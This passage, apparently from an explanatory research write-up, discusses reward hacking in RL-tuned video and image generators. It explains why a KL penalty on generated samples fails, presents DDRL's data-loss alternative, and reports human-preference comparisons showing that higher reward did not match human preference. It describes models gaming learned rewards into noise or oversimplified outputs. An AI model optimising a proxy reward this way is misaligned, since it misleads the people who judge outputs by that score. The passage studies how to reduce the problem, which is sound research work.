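One report traces reward hacking to where the usual KL penalty is applied. The penalty compares the tuned and original models on half-finished pictures that the tuned model produces. As these pictures become stranger, they leave the range on which the original model was trained, and its predictions for them are no longer reliable. In one run with a heavy penalty, noise patterns still appeared in the videos even though the KL divergence stayed steady.

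DDRL replaces the penalty with the ordinary pretraining loss on a fixed set of data, either real or generated in advance by the original model. In simplified form, it minimizes

(prediction error on the data) − A·log π(step)

where A is the advantage divided by β, and π(step) is the probability of a sampling step. With data from the original model, the theoretical optimum is the same exponential tilt as before. The difference is that the constraint now acts on normal examples, where the model's training is sound.

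In a first comparison, people preferred videos from models trained with DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO to the original model's in 4 to 8 percent of cases, preferred the original's in 32 to 84 percent, and otherwise called a tie. They preferred DDRL's videos to the original's in 32 percent of cases and the original's in 16 percent. Ye and colleagues then ran eight comparisons with two sizes of generator, two kinds of task and two automatic rewards. People preferred DDRL to the original model and to both rivals in all eight, but DanceGRPO had the higher reward in five, so choosing a method by its reward would have picked a less preferred one in most cases.

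These votes concern video and mostly learned rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about counting or spelling. On an image task with a text reward, Ye and colleagues show that existing methods produced the same kind of oversimplified pictures as in other OCR experiments. However, the data loss may not explain all of the improvement, because Flow-GRPO used guidance in these runs and DDRL did not, and guidance alone can determine whether training is stable.
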